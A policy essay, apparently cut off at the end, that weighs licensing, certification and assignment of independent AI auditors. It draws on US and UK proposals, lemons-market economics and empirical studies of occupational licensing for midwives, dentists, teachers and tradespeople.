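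The new starting date fixes a flaw in the June draft, which could have required developers to hire a licensed IVO before any existed. It also creates an odd incentive, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence, and no developer would have to be assessed until it issued one. Once the first suitable IVO had its licence, every developer above the threshold would have to hire one within a year, even if there was still only one. To track any shortage, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others out.

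The bill would also override some state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk, and it names the Illinois act as one of the intended targets. California's register might survive because it places obligations on auditors rather than developers.

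Neither text is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would need to be reintroduced.

### The argument over licensing

Supporters of the licence think Congress is bad at writing technical rules and slow to change them. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* praises the bill because it would license organisations to judge each developer's framework instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". These organisations would compete to find better methods. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

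Fathom, which developed the IVO model, makes a different argument. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of its members writes that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that developers are racing to justify billions of dollars of investment. This is a good argument for independent assessment, but not necessarily for a licence. METR has assessed four of the leading developers without one. A licence adds a way to exclude bad assessors and a duty on developers to give approved ones access, but Congress could impose that duty without requiring a licence.

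The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to do the work to the standard the licence implies. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made this point about a similar plan from OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that many of the plan's requirements depend on earlier steps that it never mentions. Its third-party audits and tests for severe risks rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers want. It also sees little agreement on what the main risks are. And AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent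 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

This objection is especially strong against the federal texts. Before issuing a licence, the official must find every element of the applicant's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. An official who took those words literally might never issue a licence, and under the FRONTIER Act assessments would then never start. Licensing organisations with plausible plans would be workable, but developers could then advertise the approval of a federally licensed assessor, and the public would probably think the official had checked more than was possible.

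Supporters of licensing could fairly reply that methods improve when people have to use them, and that a licence can be revoked when better methods arrive. But these points support starting assessments soon, with modest claims about what they show, and a weaker credential would be enough for that.

### Rating and assigning auditors

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) lists "evaluator licensing" among the functions that a strong federal law might take over from the states. The framework would also require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also suggests a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one.

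Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, evaluators would "register" with the Commerce Department. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its account. AI companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. If Commerce had to accept everyone who signed up, the scheme would be ordinary registration, which is far weaker than a licence.

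The reaction to the draft was hostile, mostly for reasons other than the evaluators' credential. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The credential could therefore change again.

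The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, also wants to take the choice of auditor away from the company. In September 2026 it proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. A credential alone doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a client in order to be hired again. With assignment, the auditor would have a reason to please the clearinghouse instead.

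Both plans are weak because they depend on somebody knowing which auditors are good. A rating needs a track record, and missed faults in AI systems can stay hidden for years, so early ratings would probably reflect an auditor's reputation, paperwork and size. Assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only three organisations can test a model for a certain danger, and one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, the clearinghouse can only assign the third.

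### Britain starts with individuals

The British government chose to start by credentialing individual practitioners, almost the opposite of what Congress concluded. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the usual British term for checking AI systems and vouching for the results. The department also considered certifying practitioners' methods and accrediting the firms that employ them.

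The main reason was that standards were immature. An accreditation body checks a firm against an agreed description of how to do the work, and for much of AI assurance no such description exists. The roadmap did not create a certificate immediately either, but gave the preparatory work to a consortium, which launched in 2026 as the AI Assurance Consortium. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for practitioners, and guidance on the information companies should share with them. Two months before the roadmap, *Going pro?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had asked whether AI assurance should become a profession.

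One advantage of the British plan is that it would be easy to abandon. Uncertified people could keep working, so a poor certificate would waste its holders' time and fees without reducing the supply of evaluators. Holders would also keep their certificates when they changed jobs.

But the roadmap's argument against accrediting firms also applies to certifying people. If nobody has agreed on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, examiners cannot easily mark a candidate's attempt. A certificate might cover the settled parts of the work, such as ethics, record-keeping and the law, and be little evidence that its holder can find faults. Certifying individuals would also be poorly suited to work that takes a team.

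A voluntary certificate can easily become a licence. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for audits by "certified independent, external groups" and, a few lines later, describes an emerging consensus on "audits and licensing". Once a law requires an audit and accepts only certified auditors, the certificate is a licence for that audit. Certified public accountants came to have work reserved for them in this way.

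In the debate over California's new laws, some of the state's business groups similarly argued that certified professionals should carry out the audits. Companies that expect to be audited have good reason to want this, because a recognised certificate would protect them from incompetent auditors and make a clean report more persuasive. Certification would also favour professions that already issue certificates, such as accountancy, over the researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities.

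BSA, the software trade association, was worried about fragmentation. If each state writes its own rules, an evaluator might have to register in California, meet a different definition of independence in Illinois and follow a third procedure elsewhere, all for the same model. A large audit firm could absorb the cost of complying more easily than a non-profit with 25 technical staff. The FRONTIER Act would remove some of the duplication for developers, but much of it would remain for auditors as long as the state rules that apply to them survived.

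### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grades for audits. It defines an audit as outsiders rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims and comparing the developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" to do this. The paper finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

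It proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels as a remedy. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of one system over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. Readers could then distinguish a brief audit from continuous verification, even if both found no problems.

The scale would help evaluators state the limits of their work, which is one part of a good evaluation. An evaluator who spent a week on a developer's premises, with restrictions on note-taking, could not present the result as the deepest kind of audit. The scale also leaves the field open to small groups, which could do a modest audit and label it accurately.

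An assurance level measures how much the auditor could see and for how long, but not how well the auditor looked. A careless team with excellent access would still miss things, so the levels could work alongside a credential for auditors but could not replace one. Someone would also have to confirm that an audit deserved its level, because auditors and their clients would both want it to be high.

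### The White House Accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that included outside audits. The accord named no auditors and was not legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). In December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies added dates. Each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

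The published deadline specifies only that each company will hire an external auditor. Accenture, among others, already evaluates Anthropic's models, and Anthropic might be able to meet the deadline by extending that contract. METR would be an obvious candidate for all six companies, but it doesn't accept money from them.

Some auditors have asked for stricter terms. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems, calls the accord's treatment of auditors a "giant loophole" (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Desai discloses that Schellman sells this kind of accredited service. An auditor writing for Federal News Network (*I audit tech companies for a living*, 2026) also wants rules for the profession, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

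Friedman would have expected this, since he thought practitioners were usually the ones who pressed for credentials. Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong. A careful audit costs more than a careless one, and a company with a deadline and no standard to meet has little reason to pay the difference.

The accord may still influence a later credential. The auditors hired this month will have a year or more of experience with the largest developers before a federal licence could exist, and officials writing its rules will naturally consult them. New licensing laws often include grandfathering, which lets people already in an occupation stay without meeting the new entry standard. If Congress grandfathered AI auditors, the companies they audit would in effect have picked the first licence-holders.

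## When would a credential do better than an open market?

Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which buyers struggle to judge what they are getting, as the clients of AI evaluators do. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which certification or licensure improves on an open market. Most of these models assume that the buyer wants good work, but many buyers of AI evaluations don't, and that changes which remedy works.

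### How good evaluators leave the market

The original model, from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), describes a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, owners keep every car with a quality above 1. The cars left on sale have an average quality of 0.5, worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners then withdraw the best of the remaining cars. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers, on average, than they cost, so none are sold.

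This is adverse selection, a term Akerlof took from insurance. Insurers avoided covering older Americans' medical bills because higher premiums drove away healthy customers and left the insurers with sick ones.

An example with invented figures, in thousands of dollars, shows how the same thing could happen to AI evaluators. A competent evaluation is worth 150 to the client and a poor one 50. Competent evaluators won't work for less than 110, because they could earn that elsewhere, while poor ones will work for 40. There are ten of each, and each has time for one job. Clients who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 100, the average of 150 and 50, so all the competent evaluators leave. Clients then realise that only poor evaluators remain and offer no more than 50. Each remaining job is worth 10 more to the client than the least the evaluator would accept, so the ten jobs create a total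 surplus of 100. If all twenty evaluators had worked, the surplus would have been 500.

The loss in this example comes from the good work that nobody does, which Akerlof considered the major cost of dishonest selling. The clients aren't cheated, since they pay no more than 50 for work worth 50.

Competent evaluators don't always leave the market. If six in ten evaluators were competent, the average evaluation would be worth 110 and the competent ones could stay. They also leave only if they have a better option, as AI evaluators do in jobs at the companies they evaluate.

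Sellers can also reassure buyers without a credential. Akerlof's examples were guarantees, brand names, and restaurant or hotel chains. Few AI evaluators could afford to honour a guarantee after a disaster. Customers can stop buying from a brand that disappoints them, but an evaluator's client may not learn for years that an evaluation was poor. METR still has a strong reputation, partly because it publishes enough of its reasoning for other experts to criticise. A new evaluator, or one whose contracts forbid publication, can't earn a reputation this way.

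### What a certificate adds

Now suppose somebody can test evaluators accurately and a certificate costs 20. A competent evaluator needs 130 to cover the certificate and the work, and the client will pay up to 150. Competent evaluators therefore return to the market, with a surplus of 20 per job. Poor evaluators keep selling cheap work, with a surplus of 10 per job, to clients who know what they are buying. The total surplus rises from 100 to 300.

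Evaluators would buy this certificate even if no law required it, because buyers would otherwise mistake a competent evaluator for a poor one. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) similarly argues that when sellers are the ones who seek certification, buyers can draw conclusions even from its absence. The government therefore doesn't need to run the scheme, as Friedman argued about certification in general.

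However, certification can be wasteful. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) showed that practitioners may invest too much in training to stand out, and that an open market can then be better.

Certificates can also waste money, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose that seven out of ten evaluators are competent. Clients will pay up to 120 for an unknown evaluator, so nobody leaves and the ten jobs create 310. But each competent evaluator would still rather pay 20 for a certificate and charge 150 than charge 120 without one. Once all seven have done so, the total falls to 170, because they have spent 140 on certificates and the work is no better than before. A certificate is therefore most useful where good evaluators are leaving the market or staying out of it. Where they would work anyway, it mostly moves money from poor evaluators to good ones,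 and the cost of certificates uses up some of that money.

*Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) models a profession whose skill is in short supply and which attracts charlatans, people who know they lack the skill but sell the service anyway. In the model, buyers see an imperfect signal of each seller's skill, and the price already reflects the chance of hiring a charlatan. If the government exposes the charlatans, the price rises to match the better average quality, and rises further because fewer sellers are competing. Buyers end up worse off, even when the government's information is perfect. Certification still raises the combined welfare of buyers and sellers, because it matches them better and sellers gain more than buyers lose.

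This is a serious warning for AI evaluation, where skill is scarce. The result depends on the supply of skilled people staying fixed even when fees rise. That is roughly true over a year or two, since an expert in biosecurity takes a long time to train. It is less true over a decade, or if higher fees would persuade people at AI companies to become independent evaluators. The model also counts only the welfare of buyers and sellers, so a rule that made developers pay more for evaluations could still be worthwhile if it protected everyone else.

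### When a licence does better

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, asked whether a minimum standard could fix a market like Akerlof's. Each good seller who joins such a market raises the average quality buyers expect, which raises the price all sellers receive. Too few good sellers join because each gets only a small part of that benefit. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, which raises the average quality and the price and attracts better sellers. But it also eliminates whatever value the excluded sellers provided. Leland concluded that a standard raises welfare in some markets but not in all.

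The blog Healthcare Economist, which works through Leland's model, lists three conditions that favour licensing: buyers care a lot about differences in quality, they keep buying when the price rises, and good quality is cheap to provide. Legally required audits meet the second condition, because developers must buy them at almost any price. AI evaluation does badly on the third, because good evaluations are expensive to provide. If competent evaluators in the example wanted 135 instead of 110, a licence costing 20 would raise that to 155, more than the work is worth to clients. Poor evaluators would be barred and competent ones would stay away, so nobody would do evaluations.

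Adverse selection therefore does not by itself justify a licence, as Metzger concluded in a Federal Trade Commission working paper that re-examined Leland's model. In practice, licensing may cause a loss on average. For occupations that only some American states license, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate the loss at 12 per cent of the surplus the occupation creates.

With the original figures, a licence costing 20 beats an open market. It loses 100 by eliminating the ten poor evaluators' jobs and adds 200 by bringing back the ten competent evaluators. But certification creates 300, because it brings back the competent evaluators without banning the cheap work. Leland assumed in his model that certification and similar remedies were too expensive to use.

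An inexpensive evaluation is sometimes enough. A shop with a simple chatbot may want only a quick check and know that it is getting one. Friedman describes a lawyer who told a professional meeting that restricting entry to the law was like forbidding carmakers to produce anything below the standard of a Cadillac. An audience member accepted the comparison but defended the restriction, saying that the country needed all its lawyers to meet that standard.

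External harm, meaning loss to people who neither bought nor sold the evaluation, can justify banning the cheap work. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw calls protection from such effects an "age-old justification for licensure". In the example, each poor evaluation is worth 10 more than it costs to produce, so banning it is a gain only if it does more than 10 of harm to outsiders. The table shows the total surplus from the twenty evaluators, first with no external harm and then with harm of 25 from each poor evaluation.

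| Rule | Who works? | Total with no external harm | Total with external harm of 25 per poor job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Ten poor evaluators | 100 | −150 |
| Certification | Ten competent, ten poor | 300 | 50 |
| Licensure | Ten competent evaluators | 200 | 200 |

For dangerous capabilities, the threshold of 10, meaning $10,000, is very low. A poor evaluation would cause that much expected harm by adding a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. For the shop's chatbot, the expected harm to outsiders might never reach that amount.

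Making cheap evaluations illegal protects people if the client would then hire a competent evaluator or delay the release. If the client would instead release the same system with no evaluation, the ban protects people only from false reassurance, and the client misses the faults that even a poor evaluator would have found. A licence is therefore much harder to defend for voluntary evaluations than for those the law requires.

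### Who gains from a higher standard

Shapiro treats a licence as a requirement to invest in training. Trained practitioners find careful work easier, so they have less reason to skimp, which matters when clients cannot see how much care went into a job. Licensing therefore benefits clients who value quality highly, at the expense of those who don't. A hospital buying an audit of a diagnostic system would probably be glad that every evaluator had been trained, while a shop that cared less about quality would have to pay for training it had no use for.

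In Shapiro's model, compulsory licensing may raise the total surplus if clients can't observe how much training a practitioner has had. If they can observe it, those who want a trained practitioner will pay for one, and forcing everyone to train leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. AI evaluators fall between these cases, because clients can check their degrees, published papers and previous employers, but not what they learned from years of confidential testing.

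Who sets the standard also matters. Leland found that a profession that sets its own is likely to set it too high. Suppose the ten licensed evaluators in the example each charge 135. Each earns 5 after costs and each client gains 15, for a total of 200. A harder examination then keeps out three of the ten, all of them competent, and the shortage pushes the fee up to 145. The seven who remain earn 15 each, so the profession's profit rises from 50 to 105. The profession would therefore vote for the harder examination, and could sincerely describe it as raising standards, even though the clients' gain falls from 150 to 35 and the total falls to 140.

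Friedman thought American doctors had done much the same. During the Depression of the 1930s, the American Medical Association's council on education wrote to medical schools, saying they were admitting more students than they could properly train. Within a year or two, every school had cut its intake. No body in AI evaluation has that kind of power, though existing evaluators could gain some of it by advising the officials who write the licensing rules.

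### Clients who want a pass

Now suppose the client does not want faults in its system found, because it needs a clean report to win a contract. The system has a serious fault, and a clean report is worth 100 to the client whoever signs it. A poor evaluator will miss the fault and charge 45, while a competent one would find it and charge at least 130. The client will knowingly choose the poor evaluator, and a certificate would only help it identify the competent evaluators it wants to avoid.

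Certification can still work if the people who rely on the report insist on a certified evaluator. An insurer or a large business customer can do that, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool can't, nor can someone who might be injured in an AI-assisted attack. Auditors in New York have had clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to post the result.

Car inspections show how strong this incentive can be, because drivers often care more about passing than about what comes out of their exhausts. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses records of more than 15 million inspections in Chile, where the transport ministry decides which companies may inspect cars in each area. When a new competitor entered an area, the chance that a car would pass at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for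 emissions tests rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so the company was rejecting only half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20 per cent. This happened even though every inspector had the ministry's permission to operate and could lose it for cheating.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They also surveyed state websites and found that 27 states left inspections to several licensed private firms.

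Requiring clients to use certified evaluators, which amounts to licensing, would stop them from hiring cheaper, uncertified ones. But a competent evaluator can still choose to be lenient. The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to undergo yearly audits since 1996. Auditors there work in teams of four with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertifies them every two years. An audit firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the factory chooses and pays the firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than an honest auditor would usually have spent on the measurements.

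The researchers and the regulator then tested a new system on a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. Each factory in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False passes fell by 80 per cent, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better people.

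Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed to the gain. The repeat visits would be the hardest to copy for AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions within a couple of weeks, but repeating a study of a model's dangerous capabilities would take another group of scarce specialists.

Barahona and colleagues would go further and give each area's car inspections to a single company, which would have no rivals to undercut. Their second choice is to assign drivers to stations and charge them to switch. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors milder measures. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, everyone else involved would disclose theirs, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditor and client. The developer would still hire its own auditor, so the auditor would still want to be hired again.

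Liability is another answer. Friedman imagined letting anyone practise medicine as long as they paid for harm they caused through fraud or negligence. Suppose each poor evaluation does 30 of harm on average. If evaluators had to pay for all of it, a poor one's costs would rise from 40 to 70, above a fee of 50, and it would leave the market without anyone testing it. But victims can sue only over faults that come to light. If each fault has a one in twenty chance of surfacing each year and victims have five years to sue, the poor evaluator can expect to pay only about 7, so it can still make a profit.

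Making developers liable for disasters would give them a reason to find faults before release, and a certificate would then help them choose an evaluator. It would also give them a reason to avoid putting those faults in writing, since a report could be used against them in court. Liability is least reliable for the largest catastrophes, because the damages could exceed what any developer can pay.

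### When the test makes mistakes

The results so far for the certificate and the licence depend on a perfect test. Suppose the test misjudges one evaluator in ten, so that nine competent evaluators and one poor one pass, and only those who pass pay the 20. Clients will then pay up to 140 for a certified evaluator, which still covers the competent evaluators' costs of 130, but the total surplus under certification falls from 300 to 260. If the test misjudges two in ten, clients will pay only 130, and competent evaluators gain nothing by staying. With any more errors, the competent evaluators leave again and only poor ones want the certificate.

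Allowing candidates to retake the test makes this worse. Friedman noticed that people who keep trying for a licence are likely to get one eventually. If a poor evaluator has a one in ten chance of passing on each attempt, about four of the ten poor evaluators would pass within five attempts. Even if all ten competent ones also passed, clients would pay only about 120, and the scheme would collapse. Poor evaluators have a strong incentive to keep trying, because a certificate lets them charge a competent evaluator's fee for work that costs them 40.

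Wrongly failing a competent evaluator does more damage under a licence than under certification, because the evaluator then cannot work at all. Under certification, clients who already know the evaluator's work can still hire them, and the job creates a surplus of 40. The external harm from each poor job would therefore have to exceed about 14, instead of 10, before a licence did better than certification. The true figure would be higher still, because a competent evaluator also prevents harm to outsiders. If a missed fault could kill thousands of people, barring an evaluator who would have found it could lead to those deaths.

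A profession that set its own pass mark would have little reason to worry about setting it too high. A higher mark keeps out more poor evaluators but also more competent ones, and the people who have already passed benefit from both.

When clients want a pass and must use a certified evaluator, they will look for a careless one who got certified anyway. If one in ten certified evaluators is careless and spends a fifth of the usual time on each job, that evaluator can do five jobs while the nine competent ones do one each, and so take more than a third of the market. Gujarat limits each audit team to 15 factories a year, which at least caps the number of clients a lenient team can serve.

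Making evaluators liable for careless work requires no entrance test, but a court would have to decide afterwards whether an evaluation had been careless, which may be just as hard as testing evaluators in advance. Changing who pays evaluators depends less on such a test, since in Gujarat the same auditors became more truthful when the payer changed. But it would not give a poor evaluator the skill to find a hidden fault, and a developer that sincerely wanted its faults found could no longer choose a better one.

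## Does licensing improve the quality of a service?

Most studies find no detectable difference in quality between places with strict licensing rules and places with loose ones. The clearest exception is midwifery in the early twentieth century, when American states first required midwives to hold a licence and fewer women died in childbirth. How far this applies to AI evaluators depends on why licensing worked for midwives when it made no visible difference in so many other occupations.

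The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, reviewed 19 studies of how licensing affects consumers. Three found that licensing helped, four found that it did harm, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), another research group.

Such a count is crude because it gives a small survey the same weight as a study of a million transactions. A neutral result may also mean only that the study was too small to detect an effect. But economists with no obvious stake in the answer have interpreted the evidence similarly. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) lists null or negative results for electricians, building contractors, dentists, accountants, physicians and Uber drivers, and describes findings of better quality as rare.

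### The first licences for midwives

In 1900 most American women gave birth at home, attended by a doctor or a midwife. Most midwives had no formal training. Nearly half of all deaths in childbirth came from puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry on their hands and clothes. Twenty-two states began requiring midwives to hold a licence between 1900 and 1940.

The states acted in different years, which gave Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, a natural experiment. They collected yearly death counts from the Census Bureau, including figures from before and after the law for 18 states. They then estimated an equation of this form:

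ln(maternal deaths per 100,000 births) = b × (licence required) + state effect + year effect + other controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that reached the whole country at once, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The other controls include the number of doctors, women's right to vote and public spending on maternal health. With these controls, b measures the change in deaths that coincided with a state's own law.

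Their estimates of b were close to −0.08, which means licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. At the time about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births, so the laws prevented roughly 45 deaths per 100,000 births. The effect on midwives' patients must have been larger, because midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If doctors' patients gained nothing, deaths among midwives' patients fell by about 18 per cent.

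States that licensed midwives might also have been improving public health in other ways, so Anderson and colleagues checked for this. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall faster in the years before a licensing law. If knowledge of hygiene had been spreading generally, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. Attendants sometimes hid a death in childbirth by writing another cause on the certificate, but deaths recorded under the causes they were most likely to write instead did not rise. In the same comparison across 539 towns and cities, maternal deaths fell by between 7 and 22 per cent, depending on the controls. The effect on infant deaths was smaller and less certain.

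Licensing requirements varied widely between states, and the least demanding seem to have produced much of the benefit. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. In South Carolina this consisted "principally of what not to do", along with simple rules of cleanliness. These laws reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. Laws that required an examination did no better. Laws that required graduation from a midwifery school may have done better, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the three kinds of law had different effects.

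Enforcement also seems to have mattered. Deaths fell by about 9 per cent in cities, where officials were stricter by many accounts. In rural areas the fall was less than 4 per cent and could have been due to chance.

Doctors led the campaign for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Most states had licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the time of the campaign found that mothers attended by doctors were more likely to die than mothers attended by trained midwives. Doctors may have been called to more of the difficult births. But despite their longer training and higher standing, they also used forceps too readily and often came to births from patients with infectious diseases without washing their hands.

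### Raising a bar that already exists

Dentists already needed a licence when Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle studied whether a licence that was harder to get produced better dentists. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used data on the dental health of people entering the United States Air Force, who had grown up under different states' licensing rules.

The NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a summary of an early version of the paper, describes two measures of a state's strictness. One was the share of candidates who passed the state's examination, which averaged about 85 per cent, and the other was whether the state accepted dentists licensed elsewhere. Strict states passed fewer than 80 per cent of candidates and restricted dentists licensed elsewhere, while lenient states passed more than 90 per cent and let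 those dentists transfer more easily. Recruits from strict states had no better teeth, although moving from the most lenient rules to the strictest raised dental prices by 14 to 16 per cent.

This is good evidence against making a dental examination harder. It is little help in predicting what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry, because even the lenient states tested their dentists. Recruits' teeth are also an imperfect measure of dentists' skill. Their condition depends partly on diet and brushing, and it would not reveal rare disasters such as deaths under anaesthetic.

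Studies of teachers have had less uniform results. By 1999 more than 40 American states required prospective teachers to pass a test. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, Angrist and Guryan (2003) used a large survey of schools and their staff to compare teachers in states with and without a test, judging quality by the teachers' educational background. Testing raised teachers' pay, by 3 to 5 per cent according to the NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003), but the teachers were no better educated.

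Angrist and Guryan offer a reason why a test might fail to raise quality. A test sets a minimum for the skills it measures, but applying takes time and money, which may especially deter the best candidates. An able graduate with other offers has less reason to sit an extra examination. This concern is stronger for AI evaluators, whose other offers come from some of the richest companies in the world.

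Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, studied the full range of state requirements for new teachers, not just tests. They recorded 37 kinds of requirement in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1991 to 2007, according to *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*, an account from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The researchers measured teacher quality by how selective the teachers' colleges were. Under stricter rules, the weakest secondary school teachers came from more selective colleges than before, and schools with many poor or minority pupils did not significantly lose out.

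The two findings are compatible, because a rule can remove the weakest candidates while barely changing the average. Suppose a new requirement replaces the bottom 5 per cent of teachers with people who scored 100 points higher on a college entrance test. The average score rises by only 5 points, which a survey could easily miss. For AI evaluators, the weakest may matter more than the average, because clients who want a clean report will seek them out.

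But neither study measured teaching. A teacher may be excellent or dull regardless of how selective their college was. Research on pupils is less encouraging. The Archbridge Institute, a think tank, found little evidence that making teacher tests harder had improved pupils' results. It recommends that states require evidence that an entry test predicts who will teach well.

### What customers look at

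The largest of these studies uses data from a website where Americans hire electricians, painters, roofers and other tradespeople. A customer describes a job, and several tradespeople send quotes. The customer sees the price of each quote, along with the tradesperson's star rating, number of past reviews and, in some cases, a badge confirming that they hold a licence.

Farronato and colleagues tested whether the badge affected customers' choices by comparing hiring before and after it appeared. When a tradesperson uploaded proof of a licence, the website typically took about six days to check it before displaying the badge. The tradesperson was equally qualified before and after the check, so any jump in hiring could be attributed to the badge. Comparing tradespeople with and without badges would have been misleading, because licensed tradespeople might win more work just by being better.

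The badge made no detectable difference to a tradesperson's chance of being hired across nearly 1.9 million quotes. A first review raised that chance by 2.8 percentage points, when only about 7 per cent of quotes led to a recorded hire. Even on an estimate relatively favourable to the badge, it helped a tradesperson about as much as cutting a $200 quote by $3.

A separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for work on their homes had similar results. Asked for up to three reasons for their choice, half of the respondents mentioned price and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned a licence. About 61 per cent were sure that the person they hired had a licence, but about half of those had found out only when they signed the contract. More than a third did not know whether the law required a licence.

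Licensing could benefit even customers who ignore licences, if the law had already removed the worst tradespeople, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states. They scored the strictness of each state's rules for 18 occupations by combining fees, examinations, education, experience and minimum age. Rhode Island required plumbers to be at least 22, have five years' experience, pass two examinations and pay $737 in fees, which made its rules much stricter than average. Massachusetts only required painting contractors to pay $250, so its rules scored well below average.

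Across more than 900,000 requests, a typical increase in the strictness of licensing (one standard deviation) was associated with 2.2 per cent fewer quotes and 3.2 per cent higher prices. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the website again. About 48 per cent of completed jobs earned five stars, and the estimates are precise enough to make a rise of more than about one percentage point in that share unlikely. There was weak evidence of better ratings on jobs expected to cost more than $1,000, but with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

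Farronato et al. (2024), the published version of the study, reached the same conclusions and added some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. If so, a licence should matter more to customers in a market without reviews.

Ratings only reflect what customers notice, though, as the researchers acknowledge. A roofer might ignore basic safety measures, and the owner might not realise until long after writing a glowing review. Poor wiring can also harm a neighbour, who can't leave a rating. And mistakes that are extremely rare but very damaging might not show up even in a sample this large.

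### Why the results differ

The main studies asked different questions, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

| Occupation | What changed | Measure of quality | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | No licence to a first licence | Deaths in childbirth | 7 to 8 per cent fewer |
| Dentists | Looser to stricter licensing | Teeth of Air Force recruits | No difference |
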